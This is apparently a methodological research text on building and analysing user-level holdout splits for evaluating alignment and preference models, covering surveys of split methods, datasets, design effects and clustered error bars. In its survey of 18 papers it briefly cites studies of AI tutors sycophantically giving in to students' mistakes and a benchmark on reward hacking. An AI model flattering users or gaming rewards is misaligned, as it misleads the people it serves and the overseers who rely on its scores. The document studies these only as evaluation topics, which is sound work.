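The most detailed count of split methods comes from research on recommender systems. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, classified the split methods in 517 papers. One paper can split two datasets in different ways, so they counted each dataset in a paper separately, for a total of 1,497 cases.

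| How the researchers chose test items | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A random share, from all interactions or from each user's | 35.8% |
| Random leave-one-out, usually one interaction per user | 21.2% |
| Each user's latest interaction | 14.5% |
| The latest share or period | 12.3% |
| A fixed split or one from earlier work | 8.4% |
| A hybrid or custom method, or cross-validation | 4.1% |
| Not declared | 3.7% |

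The table has no separate row for holding out whole users. Mancino and colleagues describe this as a hybrid method, so most such cases probably fall within the 4.1 percent.

The names of splits can also be misleading. In recommender research, a "user-wise" split divides each person's history between training and test. In medicine, a "subject-wise" split keeps all of a person's data on one side. Many recommender studies also delete test items from users absent from training, which removes any new users that a random split placed only in the test set.

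Security research on language models is a closer field. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) checked 72 papers for nine common pitfalls. Two reviewers read each paper separately and could mark a pitfall "unclear from text". Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7 percent of the pitfalls they contained. One pitfall was data leakage, but the reviewers looked for test items in the training data, not for people who appeared in both the training and test data.

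*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of language research from 2018 to 2025, found that papers often leave out details about their annotators. It treats work by two different pools of annotators as two experiments, even within one paper. A count of labeler splits would need a similar rule.

### How to classify a split

A survey of alignment papers could adapt the rules from the clinical review by Saeb and colleagues. They classed a study as split by person if it used a term such as "subject-wise", stated that no one in the test set was also in the training set, or supplied IDs that showed no overlap. Two of the researchers coded the studies and settled four disagreements. If a study met none of their conditions for either kind of split, they labeled it "unknown" and left it out.

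For alignment papers, the passage that describes the split can determine the category:

- **Organization, user or labeler.** The passage names one of these as the unit, or states that nobody in the test set supplied training data.
- **Prompt.** All items with the same prompt or conversation stay together, whoever wrote them.
- **Source or template.** All items from one dataset or one pattern stay together.
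- **Random.** The researchers divide individual items without grouping them.
- **Not stated.** The passage gives only proportions, such as 90 and 10 percent.
- **No user exists.** Models or templates produced the prompts, and the researchers describe no other grouping.

A paper with several tests goes under the one that holds out the largest group.

The "not stated" papers should stay in the total. Suppose that 10 papers split by user, 10 split by prompt and 30 don't state the unit. The rate of user-level splits is 20 percent if the last group is counted and 50 percent if it is left out. Baygin and colleagues treat a missing unit as a reason to ask for clarification, since it does not prove that the analysis is wrong.

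### Which datasets identify contributors?

Researchers can hold out users only if the data shows which items came from the same person. The table covers widely used datasets. A "code" is a random or scrambled identifier that replaces a name.

| Dataset | Contributor codes | Split supplied |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | None in the preference data | Training and test |
| Stanford Human Preferences | None for the Reddit users who voted | Training, validation and test, by Reddit post |
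| OpenAssistant | A code for each message's author | Training and validation |
| PRISM | A code for each participant | Eldagla and colleagues used a published split with the same people on both sides |
| Community Alignment | A code for each participant | Eldagla and colleagues made their own, by conversation turn |
| HelpSteer | None in the main files | Training and validation |
| UltraFeedback | None, but each prompt has a source label | None in the original release |
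| Chatbot Arena | A code for each voter in some releases | None |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | None | None |
| WildChat | Scrambled IP address, with country and state | None |

HH-RLHF includes codes that identify participants in its records of people trying to provoke harmful answers. A developer could therefore test a safety filter on attackers who were absent from the filter's training data, but could not split the preference data by person because it lacks these codes.

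In UltraFeedback, a language model judged the answers, so there are no human labelers to hold out. One of its nine prompt sources is ShareGPT, a collection of chats that people shared, but the dataset doesn't identify the users in those chats.

Chatbot Arena's user codes are enough to group votes by person. The data had no user profiles, so *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) used Arena users' histories to summarize their preferences.

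WildChat's IP addresses are a rough substitute for user IDs. To remove likely shared networks, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* dropped addresses with conversations from more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses, but they accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total.

After this filter, 1,830,631 addresses remained, with an average of 1.4 conversations each, so at least 62 percent must have had only one. Some of those addresses may belong to people whose address changed, so a split by address could put the same person on both sides.

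Researchers using LMSYS-Chat-1M have to group conversations by something other than user. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) measured whether people leave a conversation after a chatbot refuses a request. To calculate margins of error, Kireyev grouped WildChat conversations by address and LMSYS conversations by near-duplicate prompt. Grouping by near-duplicate prompt accounts for repeated text, but it can't connect one person's requests on different subjects.

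### What 18 papers report

Five of the 18 papers build user simulators, which are models that play a chatbot's user. They are *Flipping the Dialogue*, *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* by Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) and the study by Suh and colleagues.

Three papers predict individual people's judgements or choices: *PerSPL* (2026), *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) and *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026).

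Six are about preference training in general:

- *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026)
- *Towards Spec Learning* (2026)
- *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025)
- *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025)
- *BridgeAlign* (2026)
- *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024)

The last four papers concern safety. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) trains classifiers to spot harmful answers, and *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tests whether AI tutors give in to students' mistakes. The benchmark by Quan and colleagues covers reward hacking. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), Han and Takahashi try to restore safe behavior that models partly lost in later training.

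| Paper | How it describes the split | Category |
|---|---|---|
| *Flipping the Dialogue* | All of a user's conversations go to one set | User |
| Suh and colleagues | Only proportions in the main text; by scrambled IP address in an appendix | User |
| Gul and colleagues | Main text refers to *Flipping the Dialogue*; an appendix gives the split by user | User |
| *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* | 128 of 1,288 PRISM users form the test set; two training stages use different users | User |
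| *Beyond Borrowed Histories* | "Each user's dialogues are split by complete session" | Prompt |
| *PerSPL* | Separate scores for users in training and new users | User |
| *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* | Two groups of users; trains on one and also tests on the other | User |
| *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* | 5 percent of labels for testing, with every annotator also in training | Random |
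| *Less Data, Better Alignment* | 95 percent of prompts for training, 5 percent for validation, no overlap | Prompt |
| *Towards Spec Learning* | A hash of each preference pair decides its side | Random |
| *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* | Sets are "disjoint at the prompt-example level" | Prompt |
| *Hierarchical Alignment* | HH-RLHF's own training and test sets, with checks of row IDs and prompt text | Prompt |
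| *BridgeAlign* | Synthetic prompts, with a check for overlap with nine benchmarks | No user exists |
| *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* | "We reserve 10% of the data for the validation set" | Not stated |
| *Do Encoders Suffice?* | All rows with the same question stay together | Prompt |
| *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* | All variants of one "trap family" stay together | Source or template |
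| Quan and colleagues | Identical prompts stay together; another test holds out whole datasets | Source or template |
| Han and Takahashi | About 60 and 40 percent of benchmark prompts, by stratified shuffle | Random |

Six papers in the sample split by user, five by prompt, two by source or template and three at random. One doesn't state the unit, and one has no users. None splits by organization or labeler, although InstructGPT's developers tested both in 2022. Papers that describe their split clearly are easier to find, so the sample probably underrepresents papers that don't state the unit.

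Part of the pattern is explained by which datasets identify their users. Three of the preference-training papers use HH-RLHF, which has no IDs for the people who made its comparisons. Four of the six papers that split by user rely on WildChat or PRISM, which identify users at least roughly. Personalization researchers also have a direct reason to test on new users, because their products must adapt to new users. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), which is outside the sample, also tests on new users separately, with 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs from each.

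A paper without a user-level holdout may still use the right test. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* trains a separate simulator for each person, so it needs to test each simulator on other conversations from the same person. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* studies which known annotators a model predicts well, so every annotator has to appear in training.

The safety papers mostly guard against text being repeated across the split. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, 16 models answer each question, so a random split would put answers to the same question on both sides. The sycophancy benchmark has 3,240 test cases in 360 families of nine variants each, and it keeps each family on one side of the split.

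Suh et al. and Gul et al. state only in their appendices that they split by user, so a reader who checks only the main text would miss two of the six user-level splits.

### What one extra user-level test revealed

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* shows how much a user-level test can change how a result is interpreted. The paper examines whether a personalized model uses a person's history. Its main test splits the data by time, so the same people appear in training and test. The researchers then divided 323 users into two groups, trained on each group in turn, and tested every model on both. Accuracy averaged 78.4 percent for users seen in training and 73.8 percent for new users. Each group played both roles, so the 4.6-point gap can't come from one group being easier to predict.

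In another experiment, the researchers trained a model after replacing each person's history with a similar person's. Accuracy was 78.9 percent, almost the same as the 79.4 percent with the correct histories. When they gave this model people's own histories, accuracy fell to 76.1 percent. The model had apparently learned to use each borrowed history to identify the person it was paired with.

A small pilot on movie tags suggests the same. For new users, the model scored 50.0 percent when given the user's own history, 49.6 percent with a random person's, and 45.1 percent with none. Having some history helped, but it hardly mattered whose it was. The pilot used one training run and 692 questions, so small differences may be due to chance.

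### Why reporting is uneven

Many benchmarks come with a fixed split, and researchers who want comparable scores have to use the same test set. *PersonalLLM* (2024) has 9,402 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. This split tests performance on new prompts, so researchers who also want to test on new users have to create them. Wang and colleagues, for example, added 20 simulated users not seen in training.

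WildBench, which Suh and colleagues use to test assistants, consists of 1,024 conversations held out from the WildChat release. The people who wrote these conversations may also have written others in the rest of WildChat.

Synthetic data doesn't come from users, so it can't be split by user. *BridgeAlign* found no overlap between its generated prompts and nine benchmarks, using both MinHash and a search for shared 13-word sequences. These checks are useful for detecting copied text, but no similar check for shared users is possible.

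Commercial secrecy limits what outsiders can learn about the largest datasets. *Llama 2* (2023) describes more than a million comparisons that Meta collected in 14 weekly batches, which grew as more annotators joined. A test on the last batches would have included some new annotators, but also answers from newer versions of the model, so it could not have isolated the effect of new annotators.

Outsiders similarly can't tell from recent system cards whether test users also supplied training data. Without knowing this, a reader can't treat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra test on staff coding tasks or its replay of ChatGPT conversations as a user-level holdout. Overlap is plausible in the replay because everyone in it allowed OpenAI to use their data. A laboratory could resolve the question by publishing the share of test users who have any items in the training data.

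### Releasing IDs or only the split

The main argument against releasing IDs is that they link everything a person wrote. Someone might mention an unusual job in one conversation, a small town in another and an illness in a third. Each detail could fit thousands of people, but together they may identify one. The harm is hard to undo, since others may have copied the data before the publisher withdraws it.

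Scrambling an IP address gives limited protection. The older, still common type has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so someone who knows the scrambling method could apply it to all of them and look for matches, unless the publisher mixed in a secret value first. Leaving out IDs also gives incomplete protection, because writing habits can still link a person's prompts.

Without user IDs, outsiders can't check whether the same people appear in both the training and test sets, or whether a few people wrote most of the data. A publisher can solve part of this problem by privately splitting the data by user, then releasing only a "training" or "test" label for each item. If 20,000 of 100,000 users are in the test set, a "test" label reveals only that the item's author is one of those 20,000.

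Ten numbered groups would be more useful, because researchers could rotate which group they hold out. A personal code would let anyone tell for certain whether two items share an author, but with 100,000 users who contribute equally, two random items with the same group number have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing one.

Publishing many different splits would undo this protection. Suppose the publisher randomly divides the same 100,000 users in half 17 times and releases all the labels. There are 2¹⁷, or 131,072, possible sequences of labels. About 47 percent of users would have a unique sequence, which would work as an ID. Group numbers also protect organizations poorly when the dataset includes only a few organizations. With ten companies in ten groups, each number would stand for one company.

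Outsiders using the label also have to trust that the publisher divided the users correctly, and they can't make a new split to answer a different question. Publishing the number of users on each side of the split would help. Baygin and colleagues similarly advise medical researchers to report the number of patients alongside the number of images.

Researchers who split someone else's dataset can publish their split without copying the text. Kireyev released refusal labels with a hash of each conversation, so anyone with access to the original data can match the labels to the conversations. A list of conversation hashes marked "training" or "test" would let others reproduce a split of WildChat.

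Such a list would also make comparisons between models more reliable. Gul and colleagues tested their simulator against the ones from *Flipping the Dialogue* and from Suh and colleagues. Each team had made its own split of WildChat, so some of the test users may have been in the older models' training data. That would probably have helped the older models, but the new simulator produced usable conversations 46.2 percent of the time, compared with 14.1 percent for the better of the older two. If the new simulator had scored slightly lower than the older ones, the possible overlap would have made the result hard to interpret.

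## How should a user-level holdout be built and analysed?

A developer has to build a user-level holdout before training starts. The analysis then has to treat each person's prompts as related, because a thousand prompts from ten people reveal less about new users than a thousand prompts from a thousand people. The construction has six steps:

1. Decide who will use the model and what will be new to it.
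2. Link accounts that belong to the same person, and people who belong to the same organization.
3. Find clusters of near-duplicate prompts.
4. Assign whole people or organizations to training, validation or test, before any stage of training.
5. Cap the number of items from each user.
6. Check whether any people or prompts still appear on both sides.

Developers should link accounts that belong to the same person before splitting the data. If they split first, they may already have trained on one of a person's accounts by the time they discover that another is in the holdout.

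### Deciding whom the test represents

An assistant for new employees at existing customers should be tested on held-out users, while one for new customers should be tested on held-out organizations. The data also has to include people like the intended users. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 5.1 percent of conversations on Copilot and 14.5 percent in WildChat. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users in their tasks and subjects. A holdout from WildChat can therefore show how a model serves other heavy users, but it is weaker evidence about occasional users.

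### Linking accounts to people

User IDs may not match people exactly, since some people may share an ID and others may have several. If someone has two IDs, their prompts can land on both sides of the split and make the model look better with new users than it is. For example, if the true participation gap is 5 points but 30 percent of the test prompts come from people who are also in training under another ID, the measured gap would be about 3.5 points.

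If Carla and Dan share an ID instead, their prompts stay on the same side of the split, so nothing leaks between them. The developer loses only some detail, because two people count as one. When it is unclear whether two accounts belong to the same person, merging them is therefore safer than separating them.

Very large shared IDs are an exception, since one university's address could combine thousands of people. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore filtered out addresses with many conversations, or with several countries or languages. They set the limit at 161 conversations because that was the highest count shared by at least ten addresses. The limit also removes individuals who use the chatbot a lot, which is a drawback if the product will have many such users.

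Such filters cannot link one person's conversations after their IP address changes. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge this and treat their WildChat results for individuals with more caution than their Copilot results, because Microsoft identified Copilot users by logins and cookies. A company using its own logs may also have billing records and email domains that link accounts to people and employers. It needs those details only to form the groups and can then replace them with random codes.

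A freelancer can also link the organizations they work for, so an organization-level holdout has to keep all of that freelancer's clients on the same side of the split or leave out the freelancer's prompts.

### When shared prompts connect everyone

Near-duplicate prompts also connect users. A developer can draw these connections as a graph, with a dot for each user, a dot for each cluster of near-duplicates, and a line from each user to every cluster that includes one of their prompts. Dots connected by a chain of lines form a component. If the developer puts each component entirely on one side of the split, no user or cluster will appear on both sides.

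In the invented data, similar messages about late journeys connect Ana and Ben, and the phrase "to a patient in plain words" connects Carla and Dan. These pairs form two components, so one can go to training and the other to test. But if Ben and Carla both paste a popular template for polishing emails, all four users form one component, which can't be split between training and test.

A standard result about random networks shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose shared prompts connect each user to c other users on average, and the connections are random. In a large network, the share S of users in the biggest component is roughly the largest solution of

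S = 1 − e^(−cS).

If c is below 1, the solution is 0, so every component is small. At c = 2, the biggest component has 80 percent of the users, and at c = 3 it has 94 percent. Real connections gather around popular templates instead of forming at random, which can merge users even faster. If half of all users have sent the same template, they are all in one component whatever else they wrote.

A component that large has to go into training. The test set would then contain only people who never sent a popular prompt or shared any prompt with someone who did, and they may be unlike most users. It is better to assign users at random, then remove the test prompts that have a near-duplicate in training. If 1,000 test users sent 10 prompts each and a fifth of those prompts had matches, the developer would lose 2,000 prompts but probably almost no users. The developer can still use the removed prompts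 to calculate a separate score for familiar requests.

Keeping components whole works better when connections are sparse. *GraphPart*, a program that keeps similar biological sequences in the same group, retains more data than methods that remove similar sequences. Developers of chat tests could combine the two approaches. Two accounts that sent the same long, unusual text may belong to one person or to colleagues, so it makes sense to group them. Text that hundreds of accounts have sent is weak evidence of who they are, so deleting the copies in the test set is enough.

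### Assigning people before every training stage

A user whose prompts appear in the reinforcement learning data is not new to the model, even if the demonstrations exclude that user. The same is true if the starting model was trained on earlier chat logs that include the user, or if another model used the user's prompts to write synthetic ones for training. The list of held-out users therefore has to exist before any of this work begins, and every team that handles the data has to follow it.

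A developer can make the assignments permanent by combining each user's code with a secret value, hashing the result, and putting users whose hashes fall in the lowest 5 percent of the range in the test set. A returning user's new prompts then go to the same side as their old ones. If the developer also sets aside some prompts from the training users, as in the three-way split, they can measure the participation gap.

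Test labels can leak into a model's inputs even when no person appears in both the training and test sets. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes software for finding leaks in medical studies and includes an example with 40 invented patients, each measured three times. A model tested on held-out patients had an AUC of 0.54, close to guessing. With the same patients held out, the AUC rose to 0.92 when the model was also given each patient's average diagnosis, calculated from the whole dataset before the split. The same leak would occur in a preference study if each labeler were given a "strictness" score based on all of their judgements, including those in the test set.

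### How one study divided WildChat

*Flipping the Dialogue*, which trained a model called UserLM to imitate chat users, followed most of these steps. It started with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat and removed near-duplicates, leaving 384,336. It identified users by their scrambled IP address and country. Within each country, it randomly assigned 90 percent of users to training, 5 percent to validation and 5 percent to test, keeping all of a user's conversations in the same set.

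Each conversation then became several samples, one for every message the model had to write and one for recognizing the end of the conversation.

| Set | Share of users | Conversations | Samples | Samples per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90% | 343,951 | 1,047,930 | 3.0 |
| Validation | 5% | 22,442 | 118,291 | 5.3 |
| Test | 5% | 17,943 | 137,224 | 7.6 |

Splitting within countries gives each set nearly the same mix of countries, although a country with few users may have none in the test set. But an address recorded in two countries could count as two users and end up in both sets. Hicke and Tomlinson found addresses with several countries in a larger release of WildChat, so they filtered them.

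The conversations are split close to 90, 5 and 5 percent, but training conversations average about two user messages and test conversations nearly seven. A few test users with very long conversations could cause this, and so could a difference in how the researchers processed the sets. Either way, comparing training and test scores would partly mean comparing short conversations with long ones. When checking a finished split, developers should look for shared IDs and near-duplicates, and also compare message counts, languages and prompts per user between the sets.

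### How much is another prompt from the same person worth?

If an assistant misunderstands one of Ana's prompts, it is more likely to misunderstand the next one, because Ana phrases both in a similar way. The second prompt therefore adds less information than a prompt from someone else would. Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment, since patients at one clinic resemble each other. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction, called the design effect. If every group has m items, it is

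1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between users. It is 0 if scores on one user's prompts are no more alike than scores on different users' prompts, and 1 if every prompt from a user gets the same score. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

The validation set for InstructGPT's reward model had 14,399 prompts from customers, an average of 27.96 per customer. The final test set had 3,196 prompts, an average of 1.81 per customer. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.7 for the validation set and 1.08 for the test set.

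| Assumed ρ | Validation set is worth | Test set is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,399 prompts | 3,196 prompts |
| 0.02 | 9,350 | 3,150 |
| 0.1 | 3,900 | 2,960 |
| 0.2 | 2,250 | 2,750 |

The validation set has more than four times as many prompts as the test set, but at ρ = 0.1 its effective sample size is only about a third larger. The averages imply that the validation prompts came from about 515 customers and the test prompts from about 1,766. The value of 0.1 is an assumption. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most values in practice fall between 0 and 0.2, but the range is very wide, so developers should estimate ρ from their own scores.

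By the same counts, customers in the reward model's training set supplied an average of 5.35 prompts each, about a fifth as many as those in its validation set. Dividing this many customers at random would have given both sets similar averages, so the validation customers were probably a different kind of customer, or the developers sampled their prompts differently.

The design effect also helps in choosing a cap on prompts per user. At ρ = 0.1, ten prompts from one user give as much information as 5.3 independent prompts, 50 give as much as 8.5, and 200 give as much as 9.6. The limit is 1/ρ, or 10, however many prompts the user contributes. A developer who expects an error rate of about 20 percent and wants a margin of error of 3 points needs about 680 users with one prompt each, 130 with ten each, or 75 with 100 each. Since a person may have to grade every answer, ten prompts per user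 is often the most practical choice.

A developer who limits the number of prompts per user should choose each user's prompts at random, not take the first ones in the log. The limit also gives heavy users less weight in a simple average, so a score meant to describe all requests has to correct for it. If someone wrote 500 prompts and the test keeps 50, each of the 50 should count ten times.

### When a few people write most of the prompts

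Real users do not all write the same number of prompts, and Rutterford and colleagues warn that using the average group size in the formula then understates the problem. A corrected version is

1 + ((1 + v²)m̄ − 1)ρ,

where m̄ is the average number of prompts per user and v is the standard deviation of that number divided by its average. If v is 0, everyone wrote the same number and this becomes the simpler formula.

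In the earlier example, 90 of the 100 test prompts come from one user and the other ten come from ten different users. The average is about nine prompts per user, so with ρ = 0.1 the simple formula gives an effective sample size of 55, while the corrected formula gives 11.

For InstructGPT, the correction could reverse which set is more informative. If the standard deviation equaled the average in both sets (v = 1), the validation set would be worth about 2,220 prompts and the test set about 2,530.

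### Margins of error that account for users

The design effect is most useful for planning, because once the scores are in, a developer can measure the uncertainty directly. A standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary across repeated tests with new samples, and a 95 percent margin of error is about twice as large. The usual formula for the standard error treats every prompt as independent, so Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error for items that come in related groups.

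To calculate it, subtract the overall average from each of a user's scores and add up the differences. Call this total D_c for user c. With n prompts in all, the clustered standard error is approximately

(1/n) · √(Σ D_c²).

Suppose 100 users write ten prompts each. Half of the users get four bad answers and the other half get none, so the overall error rate is 20 percent. The average is two bad answers per user, so D_c, each user's difference from that average, is either 2 or −2. The clustered standard error is 2.0 points, compared with 1.3 from the usual formula, and the margin of error is 3.9 points instead of 2.5. If the bad answers were distributed at random, the differences would partly cancel within each user and the two formulas would nearly agree.

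Miller measured how much clustering changes the standard error on tests with groups of related questions. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the usual one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large. Results can also be clustered by units other than passages or users. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break European law, made 600 requests by varying 60 originals, so it clusters its results by original request.

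The method needs many groups, and *LUCID* (2026), a study of how to evaluate models' reasoning, adds the condition that no single group dominates. In the example where one user wrote 90 of the 100 prompts, that user had 9 bad answers and the others had 4, for an overall error rate of 13 percent. The clustered standard error is 3.2 points, slightly less than the usual standard error of 3.4. The overall average is almost the same as the heavy user's average, so that user's differences from it nearly cancel and the formula misses most of the uncertainty about other people.

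Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values in language models, gives about 50 groups as a common minimum. It warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test designed to have a 5 percent false positive rate has a rate of 8 to 12 percent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual margins of error are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items, even if the items are independent. This supports Baygin and colleagues' advice to report each group's result separately when there are few groups.

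### Resampling whole users

Another way to estimate the uncertainty is the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the test:

1. From the test users, draw the same number at random, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the prompts of each user drawn and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the scores is the confidence interval.

Resampling individual prompts instead of whole users would ignore the similarities within each user. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can resample whole groups automatically. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, but useful for complicated samples or measures. For example, a developer can get an interval for the participation gap by resampling the training users and the absent users separately and subtracting the two error rates each time.

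Resampling groups can leave the conclusion unchanged. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares research ideas from language models, has 1,200 pairs of ideas in 200 groups. Resampling groups made the confidence intervals for four models 11 to 27 percent wider, but the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 repetitions. However, the bootstrap can't make up for having too few users, because resampling the same eleven users thousands of times adds no information about anyone else.

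When two models answer the same prompts, Miller advises subtracting their scores prompt by prompt and calculating the clustered standard error of the differences. Some users write harder prompts, which lower both models' scores, and the subtraction mostly removes this shared effect. This makes the comparison more precise than treating the two scores as separate measurements.

Analysts can also use a statistical model that gives each user their own adjustment. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), such a model accounts for similarity within groups in the same way as Miller's formula if all of a group's items are equally related. In chat data, a disagreement between the two methods might mean that prompts from the same conversation are more alike than prompts the same person wrote months apart.

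Whichever method they use, developers should group the scores by the unit they held out. If the test is meant to represent new companies, they should resample companies, because resampling employees would leave out the differences between companies.

### How clustering by user erased a result

Kireyev estimated how a refusal changes the chance that a user sends another message, by comparing similar prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The table shows the effects for four of the models on WildChat prompts with at least a slight sign of risky content. Effects are in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

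| Model | Conversations | IP addresses | Effect of a refusal | Interval if conversations are independent | Interval clustered by address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29,936 | 10,130 | +8.2 | +6.0 to +10.3 | −5.9 to +22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 14,966 | 10,399 | −2.9 | −4.1 to −1.7 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19,231 | 4,270 | −4.9 | −8.0 to −1.7 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 36,410 | 4,483 | −13.4 | −14.6 to −12.2 | −19.7 to −7.1 |

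With GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals seemed to make people more likely to continue, but clustering by address made the standard error 6.55 times larger, and the confidence interval then included zero. Across the 13 combinations of model and dataset in the main analysis, ten effects were statistically significant when Kireyev treated conversations as independent, and seven remained significant after clustering by address or near-duplicate prompt.

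The change is surprisingly large, because the GPT-3.5 Turbo data averages only three conversations per address. If every address had supplied three conversations with equal weight, clustering could have multiplied the standard error by at most 1.7, even with ρ = 1. Some addresses must therefore have had far more influence than others, because they had many conversations, because the analysis gave theirs more weight, or both.

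Kireyev attributes the apparent effect to persistent users. After a refusal by GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78 percent of the follow-up messages that contained any text repeated the request or pushed harder for it. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different addresses, the estimate fell to 1.9 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +7.3. The study did not test a holdout, but a safety score averaged over the same conversations could depend just as heavily on a few persistent users.

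### The average request, the average user and the worst-served tenth

An average over prompts and an average over users differ most when heavy users have different needs from light users. In the Copilot data, programming made up 5.1 percent of conversations for people active on ten days or fewer and 8.9 percent for those active on more than 25. Hicke and Tomlinson averaged each person's results within each day, then across days, and finally across people, which keeps a single busy day from dominating a person's result.

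The standard error of an average over users is simple to calculate, because each user contributes one number and these numbers are independent. In the example with eleven users, the average error rate per user is 37 percent, with a standard error of 15 percentage points. The test therefore provides very little information about the typical user, even though it has 100 prompts.

Tests such as *WILDS* report accuracy near the bottom of the range of users to identify those who are badly served, but some users will be there by chance. To check for this, a developer can randomly split each user's prompts in half, find the tenth of users with the highest error rate on one half, and measure their error rate on the other. If the difference was only chance, their error rate on the second half will be close to the average for all users. If it is still high, the developer should read those users' conversations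 to find out what they have in common.

### What a holdout costs

The most obvious drawback of a user-level holdout is that it leaves less data for training. UserLM's validation and test sets kept 40,385 conversations out of training, a little over a tenth of the total. A developer can retrain on everyone's data after the test, and the new model will probably be at least as good. But the score was measured on the earlier model, and the dataset no longer contains any users who are new to the released model.

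A holdout also loses value each time developers use its results to choose between models. Suppose ten versions of a model are equally good and the standard error of each score is 2 points. If the errors are independent, the version with the highest score will look about 3 points better than it is. Versions tested on the same prompts tend to make similar errors, so this bias is usually smaller in practice, but it grows as developers try more versions. Developers can keep it out of the test score by using a separate set of validation users to make these choices.

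Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether AI systems notice facts missing from doctors' notes. They used an automated search to improve the systems' instructions, running it on 65 consultations and holding out another 47 from the start. They also dropped five test items for all systems because an earlier search had used the consultations those items came from.

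A holdout can go out of date even if nobody uses it to choose a model. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot users' habits changed little over six months, but people who joined later behaved differently from earlier users. Setting aside a share of each month's new users keeps the test current and replaces people whose results have already influenced development. The original group is still useful for comparing new models with old ones.

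### What a paper should report

Readers need these details to judge a user-level holdout:

- whom the model is for, and whether the test holds out users, labelers or organizations
- how the developers identified people, and how many accounts they merged or removed
- when they made the split, and which training stages followed it
- the number of people, organizations and prompts on each side, with the median and largest number of prompts per person
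- how they searched for near-duplicates, and what share of test prompts still has a match in training
- error rates for training users and new users, averaged both by prompt and by user, and the result for the worst-served tenth
- confidence intervals, with the unit used for clustering or resampling
- how many times the test results influenced a decision about the model
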